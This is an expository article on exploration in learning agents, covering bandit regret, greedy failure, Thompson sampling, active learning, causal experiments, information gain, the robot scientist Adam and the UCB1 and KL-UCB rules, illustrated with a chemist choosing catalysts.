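# Exploration by Upper Confidence Bounds: UCB, UCT and Agents That Choose Their Own Experiments

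## What does it mean for an agent to choose its own experiments?

In machine learning, exploration means taking an action at least partly to learn from its result. An agent is a program that picks actions and uses their results to pick later ones. It has to explore whenever it does not yet know which options are good. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules choose optimistically, rating each option by its average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries it more often. UCT applies the same idea to sequences of actions. Developers now build both rules into language-model agents that run experiments.

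Many learning programs don't choose their own data. A program that learns to classify photographs of skin works through a dataset somebody else collected, and its guess about photograph 500 doesn't affect what photograph 501 shows. A doctor, however, sees only how patients respond to the treatments they get, not how the same patients would have responded to the others, so each prescription also determines what evidence the doctor will have (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*). Statisticians long avoided this difficulty by fixing the size and make-up of an experiment before it began. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, set out the alternative of letting both depend on the observations as they come in.

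### Three catalysts and twenty trials

Suppose a chemist has three catalysts, A, B and C, for one reaction and enough material for 20 trials. A program picks the catalyst for each trial. A trial succeeds if the yield passes a threshold. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The true success rates are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, but the program is not given these rates.

This is a bandit problem, in which the program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), and each option is called an arm. Using the catalyst that looks best so far is exploitation, and trying another one to learn about it is exploration. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a balance between staying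 with the option that has given the highest rewards and exploring others that might give higher rewards later. The program has only 20 trials, and no single trial can fully serve both purposes.

Regret measures how much reward the program's choices cost. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(t) the average reward of the arm used on trial t, then after n trials

R(n) = Σ (μ* − μ(t)), summed over t = 1, …, n.

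Using B throughout would give 16 successes on average. Each trial of A adds 0.2 to the regret and each trial of C adds 0.5. A trial of B adds nothing even if it fails, because regret depends on the chosen option's average success rate rather than the result of the trial. Theorists usually require, at a minimum, that a bandit algorithm's average regret per trial, R(n)/n, goes to zero as n grows.

### How one unlucky result can settle the matter

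The obvious program, which researchers call greedy, tries each catalyst once and then always uses the one with the best average so far. Suppose B fails on its only trial, which happens one time in five, while A succeeds and C fails. The averages are now 1 for A and 0 for the other two, so the program uses A on trial 4. A's average will drift down towards 0.6 but never reach 0, because A has already succeeded once. B's average will stay at 0 unless the program tries B again, so the program uses A for all 17 remaining trials. Its regret is 17 × 0.2, plus 0.7 for the opening round, or 4.1 successes. With 2,000 trials it would be about 400.

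B is never tried again if its first trial fails and at least one other option's first trial succeeds, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.72, or about 14%. Foster and Rakhlin give a simpler example with two options, one that always gives a reward of ½ and another that gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise 0. Greedy choice gets stuck on the worse option with probability ¼. Foster and Rakhlin attribute this to partial feedback, because the same greedy rule would be sound if every round revealed both rewards.

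A longer warm-up makes the accident rarer but doesn't rule it out. With three opening trials each, B still has a 10.4% chance of succeeding at most once, which would put its observed success rate at no more than 1/3, below the 0.6 that A's tends towards. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of warm-up trials, there are bandit problems in which greedy choice has regret that grows in proportion to the total number of trials.

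Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, show that such problems are typical, at least in a simple model with two arms. They study a stream of users who share one record of past results, each making a few choices for his or her own benefit. Although each user may explore a little within those choices, the group abandons the better arm with positive probability in every instance of the model. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds, however, that greedy choice does very well when there are a great many arms. Some exploration then happens without being planned, because plenty of good arms are left when a few have bad luck, but a chemist with three catalysts can't count on that.

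Robbins proposed a fix in 1952. His example was two coins of unknown bias that pay $1 for each head. Picking one at random and sticking to it can earn up to 50 cents a toss less, on average, than always tossing the better coin. Staying after a head and switching after a tail cuts the worst long-run loss to 17.2 cents a toss. To bring it to zero, Robbins reserved an ever-sparser set of tosses for each coin, and on the rest he tossed the coin with the higher average so far. For example, tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on could go to the first coin, and tosses 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on to the second. Each coin's average then converges to its true probability of heads, while the reserved tosses become a negligible share of the total. But the schedule doesn't depend on the results, so a coin that is clearly worse gets as many reserved tosses as one that is nearly as good.

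To do better, a program needs some record of how unsure it is. In the Bayesian approach, it starts with a prior, a probability distribution over each catalyst's unknown success rate, and updates the prior to a posterior after every result. The Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), is convenient for success-or-failure trials and has mean α/(α+β). *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts from Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then adds 1 to α for a success or 1 to β for a failure. After its one failure, B has the posterior Beta(1, 2), with a mean of ⅓. The chance that its true rate exceeds x is (1 − x)², so there is still a 16% chance that B's rate is above 0.6. That 16% doesn't change however many more times the greedy program tries A. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes one way to use this uncertainty, which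 is to draw a random rate from each posterior and pick the arm with the highest draw. In its three-armed example, this method picks the arms with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%, whereas a greedy program would never pick the third arm.

### Earning, naming the best, and understanding

What the program should do with its 20 trials depends on what the chemist wants from them.

She may want as many successes as possible during the trials, for example because she sells what each one produces. This was Robbins's problem, and he stressed that it has "no terminal decision to make", so nobody has to declare a winner and the only difficulty is how to sample. Regret is the right measure here. Once the evidence for B is fairly strong, the program should mostly use B.

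Or she may want to name one catalyst at the end, for a factory that will use it for years. Failures along the way then cost her nothing beyond the trial itself. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial on patients with a severe disease, where testing and curing are the same act, with tests of a skin cream before it goes on sale. For the cream they measure simple regret, the gap between the best option's average and that of the option recommended at the end. Seven trials each for A and B and six for C would have a cumulative regret of 4.4, slightly worse than the greedy program that got stuck on A. In return the chemist would see B ahead of A about 71% of the time, level 16% of the time and behind 13% of the time. (Twenty trials is not many.)

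Bubeck and colleagues prove that low cumulative regret conflicts with low simple regret. If a method guarantees cumulative regret of at most a constant times ε(n), then for any three or more success-or-failure arms with distinct rates below 1, some ordering of those arms gives it an expected simple regret of at least (Δ/2)·e^(−Dε(n)), where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant. The best achievable cumulative regret grows like ln n, so a method that achieves it has a simple regret that shrinks only like a power of n, while spreading the trials evenly makes simple regret shrink exponentially. A method with low cumulative regret gives the arms that look worse only about ln n trials, and results from so few trials can easily mislead. The proof concerns the long run, and Bubeck and colleagues also find that for small or moderate n, methods built for low cumulative regret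 can still give better recommendations.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one compromise, Kasy and Sautmann's "exploration sampling", which allots trials to each option in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the posterior probability that the option is best. If the probabilities were 80% for B, 15% for A and 5% for C, the next batch would go 48% to B, 38% to A and 14% to C. The option most likely to be best never gets more than half of a batch. A 17-wave experiment in India used this rule to compare six ways of recruiting about 10,000 people for an agricultural advice service.

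The chemist may instead want to understand the reaction, for example to know how much better B is than A. Robbins worked out that the best way to estimate a difference is to give each option trials in proportion to how noisy its results are, regardless of which option is better. Success-or-failure results are noisiest near a rate of one half, so with 20 trials the worse catalyst, A, should get 11, B should get 9 and C should get none. *Beyond ATE* (2025) derives a lower limit on the error of such estimates for a given amount of regret, and finds that when treatments differ a lot across a large population, a precise estimate requires giving many people the inferior one. Choosing trials based on earlier results also complicates the later analysis, as B's average, stuck at 0, shows. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) asks whether adaptive designs are worth pursuing at all when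 researchers want valid inference, either alone or together with low regret.

### When actions have consequences

In a bandit problem, trial 12 starts from the same situation as trial 1, except that the program knows more. Often, though, each action changes the situation, or state. In a synthesis with several steps, the state is the contents of the flask. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. The program needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and it has to judge an action by where it leads as well as by its immediate reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and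 Finance* (2020) describes bandits as the special case in which the action has no effect on the state.

Some transitions can't be reversed. If the program overheats the flask and the mixture turns to tar, the material is gone. Even without accidents, real experiments use up reagents and machine time and sometimes harm people's health, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry* warns that automated reaction screening by trial and error can be extremely costly. A trial in a simulator uses only computing time, and the program can reset it. Simulation also changes what counts as a loss. When a Go program simulates possible moves before choosing one, a bad move takes as much time to simulate as a good one, and Bubeck and colleagues say that this observation led them to simple regret. But simulated trials teach the program about the simulator, which may not match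 the laboratory.

Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying general reaction conditions by bandit optimization*, used both kinds of trial on a real version of the catalyst problem. Their arms were reaction conditions, such as the choice of ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst and tunes it), and they wanted the conditions that work best on average over many starting materials. They first had bandit algorithms choose among experiments whose results chemists had already published, repeating each campaign 500 times from random starts, which would be impractical in a laboratory. Within 100 experiments, the algorithms improved the accuracy of finding the best conditions by 28%, 31% and 8% on three datasets, compared with testing all conditions equally and picking the best performer. The team then used new laboratory data on three reactions and found the most general conditions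 after surveying less than 15% of the possibilities.

Experts had listed those possibilities. This is normal. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* describes chemists choosing the initial reaction space from experience and intuition before any optimisation begins. The experts' choices can also determine which option performs best. In one of Wang and colleagues' reactions, the ligand tBPh-CPhos had the highest average yield over the first 16 products, but Cy-BippyPhos overtook it once the team widened the test to 64.

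An agent that chooses all its own experiments may still depend on its designers for the list of options, the hypotheses it can consider and the measure of success. Can it learn from its own results that one of these is wrong, and replace it?

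## When does choosing data teach more than being given it?

Suppose the chemist has settled on catalyst B and wants to know how hot she can run it. On a temperature scale from 0 to 1, the catalyst always survives below some threshold w and always breaks down at or above it. She wants to find w to within 0.01.

Suppose a catalyst breaks down above some temperature w, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that chooses its own trials can find w by bisection. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the catalyst survived or 0.25 if it didn't. Each trial halves the interval containing w, so after 7 trials the interval is 1/128 wide. A program given trials at random temperatures can report the lowest temperature at which the catalyst broke down. This is within 0.01 of w if at least one trial fell in the 0.01 just above w. The probability that all n trials miss that range is 0.99ⁿ, or roughly e^(−0.01n), which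 drops to 5% when n = ln 20 / 0.01, or about 300.

Random trials are a weak comparison, because the chemist could also have fixed 99 evenly spaced temperatures in advance. Planning the trials this way cuts their number by a factor of three, and letting each trial depend on the last cuts it by a further factor of 14. Only the second factor grows with precision. To find w to within 0.001, bisection needs 10 trials, an even grid needs 999, and random sampling needs about 3,000.

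Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such choices. The program usually has plenty of examples, but each answer, or label, it asks for takes effort to obtain. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, points out that if learning a threshold from random examples takes a million labels, bisection takes about 20.

### When each answer rules out very little

Bisection works because every answer rules out half of what remains. Suppose instead that the reaction works in only one of 100 equal slices of the temperature scale. A failed trial then rules out a single slice. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, proves that in problems of this kind every scheme for choosing labels needs a number of them proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed, just as random sampling does. For a 95% chance of finding that slice, the chemist needs 95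 chosen trials or about 300 random ones. With 1,000 slices, she needs 950 or about 3,000. Choosing lets her avoid testing the same slice twice, but this reduces the number of trials by a factor of only about three in both cases.

A wide window is much easier to learn. If it covers a fifth of the scale, random trials hit it after five attempts on average, and two bisections of at most 7 trials each then find its edges. Dasgupta shows that the number of labels needed can range from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε within a single family of hypotheses, depending on which hypothesis is true, and the chemist doesn't know that beforehand.

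Hard cases also occur in ordinary problems. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) notes that active learning needs as many labels as passive learning in the worst case for *half-planes*, the hypotheses in which a straight line divides points on a plane into two classes. *The true sample complexity of active learning* cautions against reading too much into such results, because choice does help in the limit, often exponentially. The window example shows how both can be true. The number of trials needed to find a first success depends on the window's width, and after that each extra digit of precision takes only a few more. A chemist who needs many digits gets the exponential improvement, but gains almost nothing if the material runs out during the search.

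*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies learners that can ask about a whole region at once. If the chemist could likewise sweep the temperature across half the slices in one trial, each sweep would halve the possibilities and 7 sweeps would find the window. How much she gains from choosing therefore depends partly on which experiments her equipment allows.

Noise reduces the gain from choosing data. If a faulty thermometer gives the wrong result in the first trial of a bisection, the program searches the wrong half in the other six. Dasgupta's survey gives limits that depend on ν, the error rate of the best hypothesis, and d, a measure of how rich the set of hypotheses is. Random sampling needs on the order of dν/ε² labels to get within ε of that best error rate, and on some data no active learner can do better than dν²/ε². If the best hypothesis is wrong 10% of the time and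 ε is small, choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels on such data by a factor of at most about 10, whereas bisection without noise gives an exponential reduction.

Choosing data can even make the final answer worse. Dasgupta describes data in four groups along a line, with 90% of the points in the two outer groups. A program labels a few random points, draws a boundary between the classes, and then repeatedly requests the label of the point closest to its current boundary. If the random points all came from the outer groups, the program misclassifies one of the small inner groups and never requests a label from it. Its error stays at 5% however many labels it gets, although random sampling would eventually reach 2.5%. The greedy program made the same mistake when it stopped trying catalyst B. The remedy Dasgupta describes is to keep every hypothesis that the labels haven't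 ruled out, and to request the label of any point on which those hypotheses disagree.

### What only an intervention can show

Some questions can't be answered from passive data, however much there is. Suppose the chemist's old records show that half of her batches had a darkened catalyst. Yields were low in 80% of the dark batches and 20% of the clear ones. A dark coating may be blocking the catalyst and lowering the yield, or a failing reaction may be leaving tar that darkens the catalyst. In a causal graph, the first explanation is an arrow from darkness to low yield, and the second is an arrow from low yield to darkness. Both graphs fit the records perfectly, since 80% of the low-yield batches were dark.

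If she darkens the catalyst herself before the reaction starts, the two graphs predict different results. Yields should be low 80% of the time if darkness is the cause, but only 50% of the time if it is an effect. She could find out which is true with a few dozen runs of this experiment, but not with a million more old records.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. In each experiment the researcher sets some variables at random, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and observes the rest. For any pair of variables there are three possibilities:

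- If she randomises one and leaves the other alone, she learns whether the randomised variable influences the other.
- If she leaves both alone, she learns whether there is a direct link between them, but often not its direction.
- If she randomises both, she learns nothing about the link.

To find out how two variables are causally related, an experimenter has to randomise one but not the other in one experiment, and either randomise neither or swap their roles in another. If she can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case she needs all of them. If she can randomise half the variables at once, each experiment covers many pairs, and log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, including one in which she only observes. For 64 variables, she needs at most 63 experiments if she randomises one variable at a time, 19 if she can randomise up to eight at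 once, and 7 if there is no limit.

These numbers assume no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback loops, and that each experiment produces enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. The researcher could plan all 7 experiments before starting, without reacting to any results. In a graph with many missing links, she could use early results to finish sooner, but in the worst case the whole advantage over passive data comes from intervening.

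### Learning from somebody else's experiments

A program might learn enough from records of interventions that somebody else chose. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a program to imitate an expert that first intervened on each of five variables, then used the results to make one of them as high as possible. The causal links changed from episode to episode, but during training variable D never influenced variable E. In the tests D strongly influenced E, and the program still found the link by experimenting and earned close to the best possible reward. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the program learned to intervene on exactly those five, even for combinations it hadn't met in training.

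Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a puzzle in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward. Chinchilla could solve puzzles where the answer was a property that had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

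A program can therefore learn how to experiment from passive data, at least when the data include an expert's interventions. It still has to run its own experiments on a new problem. The causal graphs in this study were small and had no loops, and Lampinen and colleagues say they don't consider passive learning as beneficial as active learning.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) got much worse results with passive learners. They trained programs in pairs on 57 Atari video games. One program played and learned from its own play. Its twin had the same design and learned from the same data in the same order, but played only for evaluation. The twin generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for the player. In a harsher version, the twin began as an exact copy of a trained player and kept learning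 from new games played by the original. Its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the twin's weaker play to gaps in the data and the way neural networks fill them. A good player seldom makes moves it considers bad, so the data contain little about those moves and the twin's network has to extrapolate. If the player overrates a bad move, it makes the move, loses points and corrects its estimate, whereas the twin's data contain nothing to correct the same mistake. The twin did better when the player made more random moves. It also did much better when 10–20% of its data came from its own play, and it matched the player when half did.

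The active learner in these experiments chose data that suited it well. Its twin made different mistakes and could not collect data about them. Lampinen and colleagues' program probably avoided this problem because it only had to copy the expert's actions, not work out the value of actions the expert avoided.

### Measuring what an experiment can teach

A program that chooses experiments needs some way to compare them before running any. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, cites work by Lindley in 1956 that used Shannon information for this. The entropy of a set of hypotheses is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each. It is 0 bits if one hypothesis is certain and 1 bit if there are two equally likely ones. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the amount by which it should reduce this entropy, averaged over its possible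 results x:

EIG(e) = H(before) − Σ P(x | e) · H(after x).

Say the chemist thinks a bottle is equally likely to be contaminated or clean. A test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the bottle is contaminated and 0.1 if it is clean. Before the test, the entropy of her beliefs is 1 bit. Either result leaves her with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the test gives her 0.53 bits of information. If she flips a fair coin instead, her probabilities stay at one half each and she gains no information.

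Before she starts, the test and the coin each have a 50% chance of going either way. If she knew whether the bottle was contaminated, she could predict the test with 90% accuracy, but the coin would still be 50/50. The same formula for the gain can be rewritten as the entropy of the result minus its average entropy given the true hypothesis, which is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the test and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the coin.

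This also explains the difference between the threshold and the window. When every hypothesis predicts a definite result, the gain is the entropy of the result, so the best yes-or-no experiment splits the probability in half and yields 1 bit. Picking out one interval in 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, which is why bisection needs 7 trials. Testing one slice in 100 for the window yields only 0.08 bits.

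Information gain does not depend on reward. MacKay describes it as independent of any decisions later based on the data. A program that maximised it could spend many trials measuring exactly how bad catalyst C is, which is no use to a chemist who only wants good yields. MacKay also warns that all his measures assume the set of hypotheses is correct, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

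### Curiosity and the coin

In many problems, reward is so rare that it gives an agent little guidance. Designers can add a second reward for curiosity, most simply by rewarding the agent for results that it predicted badly. But an agent that keeps testing contaminated bottles soon gets only 10% of its predictions wrong, while it will always get half of the coin flips wrong, so it gets more of this reward by flipping the coin forever. In a laboratory, a loose wire that produces random readings would have the same effect.

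Researchers including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer have proposed rewarding the agent for learning progress instead, meaning the fall in its prediction error over time. The agent gets a reward while its error on the bottles falls from 50% to 10%, and nothing once the error levels off. The coin gives it no reward on average. But the agent has to estimate its progress from noisy results, and over 20 flips its error rate will typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points, which can look like progress. It also has to try an activity for a while before it can measure any progress.

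Bayesian surprise measures how far a result x changes the agent's beliefs about its hypotheses h:

S(x) = Σ P(h | x) · log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)].

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and its average over the possible results equals the expected information gain. Either result of the contamination test has a surprise of 0.53 bits, while the result of flipping a coin known to be fair has none. If the chemist is already 95% sure that the bottle is contaminated, a positive result has a surprise of 0.05 bits and a negative result has a surprise of 0.53 bits. AutoDiscovery, a research system built on a language model, uses Bayesian surprise as its reward.

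An agent that doesn't know the coin is fair can learn from the first flips. If it initially believes that every bias is equally likely, the first flip yields an average of 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, another flip yields only about 0.007 bits, so almost any other experiment is more attractive.

But this only works if the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Heads and tails provide equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so the agent's confidence keeps swinging from one wrong hypothesis to the other, and every swing counts as surprise even though the agent is learning nothing true.

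### A robot that paid for its experiments

Biologists at Aberystwyth University and their colleagues applied these ideas to yeast. They wanted a machine that could identify which gene codes for which enzyme by removing a gene and checking whether the yeast still grew on particular nutrients. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes their best-known robot, Adam, as generating its own hypotheses from a model of yeast metabolism and then designing, running and analysing the experiments. The team had tested its method for selecting experiments in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) before it commissioned Adam at the end of 2005.

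The test was to rediscover known gene functions. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight yeast strains, each missing one gene, and nine nutrients that the robot could add singly or in pairs, which made 360 possible experiments. On the project's relative scale, the cheapest nutrient cost 10 and the most expensive 9,375. The robot had at most five rounds.

Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, give the rule behind its choices. If M is the set of hypotheses still in play, the expected cost of finding the true one is

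EC(M) = min over e of [C(e) + P(e) · EC(M⁺) + (1 − P(e)) · EC(M⁻)],

where C(e) is the cost of experiment e, P(e) the probability of a positive result, and M⁺ and M⁻ the hypotheses that would survive a positive or a negative result. The cost is zero once only one hypothesis is left. Working this out exactly would mean considering every possible sequence of experiments, so the program used an approximation. It added the cost of e to the average cost of the other experiments, multiplied by the number it expected still to need. It estimated that number from the entropy of the surviving hypotheses. An expensive experiment could therefore beat a cheap one if it split the hypotheses much better.

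This rule cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. Always running the cheapest experiment was therefore about 33 times cheaper than random choice, so most of the hundredfold saving came from avoiding expensive nutrients, and reasoning about the hypotheses contributed a factor of three. The rule was about as good as the human participants, who were graduate students in computer science and biology. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* reports a tenfold saving over random choice on a genome-scale metabolic model, though only with simulated experiments.

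The robot could not distinguish between hypotheses that predicted the same results in every experiment it could run. For two of the eight genes, four possible enzyme roles remained at the end because the nutrients needed to tell them apart weren't available.

Adam later tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes whose genes were unknown, and confirmed 12 of them. It also wrongly concluded, after experiments with 11 nutrients, that the gene YIL033C codes for an enzyme called a glutaminase. The gene in fact codes for part of a kinase, a type of protein that regulates metabolism, and this could explain the same growth patterns. Sparkes and colleagues note that Adam could not consider that explanation because its model had no way to represent control by kinases. (They add that the gene may do both jobs.) MacKay warned about this weakness, and more experiments of the same kind would not have fixed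 it.

### Will programs that choose always learn more?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, makes a much more general claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only answers questions and leaves the actions to people, while an agent AI acts for itself. Branwen expects agents to win commercially because waiting for human approval slows tools down. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which examples to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. The same reasoning would apply to programs that set their own training tasks. Most data points teach a program little because it already predicts them well. Records of expert behaviour also have large gaps, since experts avoid the worst mistakes. Branwen's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then went from professional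 to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it can match any tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and a long enough horizon for its exploration to be worthwhile.

The threshold, the darkened catalyst and the Atari twins all support Branwen. The twins are especially good evidence because they failed on the kind of gaps the essay describes. The narrow window is also compatible with the proof, since an agent there does at least as well as a passive learner, though not much better. Dasgupta's four groups are a more serious problem. The program that chose its own labels could have reached an error of 2.5% by sampling at random, but its selection rule kept it at 5%. The proof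 shows what the best possible agent could do, but an actual agent may have a bad selection rule. Branwen accepts that agents can need more data than tools, because they also have to learn how to use their extra freedom, and expects them to do better in the long run. But in the four-groups case, more data doesn't help unless the rule changes.

Branwen's claim that an adaptive program has much lower regret than a fixed design in a bandit problem and is also better at identifying the best arm is too strong as well. Adaptive methods can do either, but Bubeck and colleagues' theorem means that no single method can be the best at both in the long run.

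A tool could also get many of the benefits of choice by recommending experiments for a person to run, since it would get the same results as an agent that ran them itself. In the yeast project, the selection rule needed only the list of possible experiments, their costs and the results, so it would have worked equally well with a technician in place of the robot arms. The technician would have been slower, which would have been a large loss for Adam, since it could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day. But the argument from speed is a version of Branwen's commercial argument, and speed doesn't let an agent learn more from each experiment.

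## How does an upper confidence bound decide what to try next?

An upper confidence bound keeps a program from giving up on an option after one unlucky trial, as the greedy program did with catalyst B. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced the best-known version, UCB1. The program tries every option once, and from then on it picks the option with the highest value of

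average so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of trials so far and n is the number this option has had. UCB1 has nothing to tune and doesn't need to know how many trials there will be. It only requires rewards between 0 and 1.

### Where the bonus comes from

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from the truth. If n independent rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have a true mean of μ, then for any c > 0

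P(average ≤ μ − c) ≤ e^(−2nc²),

and the same limit holds for overestimates. Suppose we accept a probability δ of being wrong. Setting e^(−2nc²) equal to δ and solving for c gives

c = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The true mean is then below the average plus c with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with 6 trials and δ = 5%, c is 0.50. Halving c to 0.25 takes 24 trials.

A fixed δ is unsuitable for a program that makes thousands of decisions, because the bound for the best option would eventually be too low and the program might never try that option again. UCB1 therefore shrinks δ over time by setting it to t^(−4). Then ln(1/δ) = 4 ln t, and c = √(4 ln t / 2n) = √(2 ln t / n).

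The fourth power is chosen to make the proof work. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of trials, but the number each option has had depends on earlier results, so the proof allows for every possible number. For the best option and one rival there are at most t² combinations, each with an error probability of at most 2t^(−4), so the total is at most 2/t². Summed over all t, this is only π²/3. The resulting bounds are very cautious, with δ at 1 in 160,000 after 20 trials.

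Since ln t keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected option slowly rises until the program tries it again. Unlike Robbins's fixed schedule of reserved tosses, UCB1 gives fewer trials to options that are clearly worse.

### One decision after 20 trials

Suppose the chemist has bought more material, and now rewards the program with the yield of each trial as a fraction between 0 and 1. The true average yields are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C. After 20 trials, the program has tried A 12 times with an average of 0.60, B 6 times with an average of 0.50, and C twice with no yield at all. Since 2 ln 20 = 5.99, the bounds are:

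- A: 0.60 + √(5.99/12) = 1.31
- B: 0.50 + √(5.99/6) = 1.50
- C: 0.00 + √(5.99/2) = 1.73

UCB1 picks C, the only catalyst that has never worked. No yield can exceed 1, so bounds this high don't rule anything out, and the ranking mostly reflects how little the program has tried each option. But two failures are weak evidence against C. If trials could only succeed or fail, a catalyst that works 60% of the time would fail twice in a row 16% of the time. One more trial of C loses 0.5 in yield on average, while wrongly giving up on a good catalyst reduces the yield of every later trial. If the optimism about C is mistaken, trying it produces the data to correct it.

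If C yields nothing again, its bound drops to 1.42 and the program tries B, whose bound is now 1.51. Trying the option with the highest bound usually lowers that bound, so UCB1 tends to keep the bounds roughly equal. We can use this to estimate how many trials each catalyst gets, assuming that each average equals its true value. B gets about 10 of the first 20 trials, A gets 6 and C gets 4. The averages matter more as trials accumulate, so B gets about 1,780 of the first 2,000, A gets 178 and C gets 43. The regret over those 2,000 trials is about 57, compared with about 400 for a greedy program stuck on A.

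### Why bad options get few trials

Auer and colleagues' proof counts how often the program can pick an option i whose true mean is Δ below the best. It picks i only if i's bound is at least as high as the best option's bound, which requires at least one of the following:

- The best option's average is so low that its bound is below its true mean.
- Option i's average is above its true mean by more than i's bonus.
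- Option i's bonus is more than half of Δ.

If none of these holds, i's bound is at most its true mean plus two bonuses, which is at most the best option's mean. The best option's bound is above that mean, so the program doesn't pick i.

The third condition stops holding once √(2 ln n / nᵢ) ≤ Δ/2, where n is the total number of trials and nᵢ is the number given to i. That happens when nᵢ reaches 8 ln n / Δ². After that, the program picks i only if one of the first two conditions holds, and the calculation above shows that this happens at most π²/3 times on average. Allowing 1 for rounding, the expected number of trials of i is at most

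8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each of these trials costs Δ. Adding up over all options gives the full bound:

R(n) ≤ 8 Σ (ln n / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ,

where the first sum covers only the suboptimal options.

For the three catalysts, the bound is about 56 ln n + 3 after n trials. After 20 trials it is 171, which is too high to be useful, because even using C every time would lose only 10. After 2,000 trials it is 429, still more than always using A would lose. After 20,000 trials it is 558, whereas always using A would lose 4,000. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only over thousands of trials, although UCB1 usually does much better than the bound.

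The average regret per trial goes to zero whatever the gaps between options are. The bound of about 8 ln n / Δ on an option's regret grows without limit as its gap Δ shrinks, but the option's total regret over n trials also can't exceed nΔ. The worst case is where these two limits are equal. The option's regret is then about √(8n ln n), which grows more slowly than n.

### How much better could another rule do?

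Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically under any rule that does reasonably well on every problem, meaning that its regret always grows more slowly than any power of n. In the long run, such a rule must try a suboptimal option at least ln n / D times, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best option's rewards from that option's rewards.

Before the program can stop trying A, it has to rule out the possibility that A is really slightly better than B and has been unlucky. A mistake here could reduce its total reward by an amount proportional to n, so it must keep the probability of one to around 1/n. Each trial of A supplies D units of evidence on average, and reaching that level of certainty takes about ln n units.

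For trials that either succeed or fail, the divergence between success rates p and q is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With the catalysts' original success rates, d(0.6, 0.8) is 0.105, so A needs at least 9.6 ln n trials and C needs at least 1.7 ln n. The lowest possible regret is then about 2.8 ln n, while the guarantee for UCB1 is 56 ln n, 20 times as much.

Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, close this gap by building the divergence into the bound. KL-UCB rates each option by the largest q for which

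n · d(average, q) ≤ ln t.

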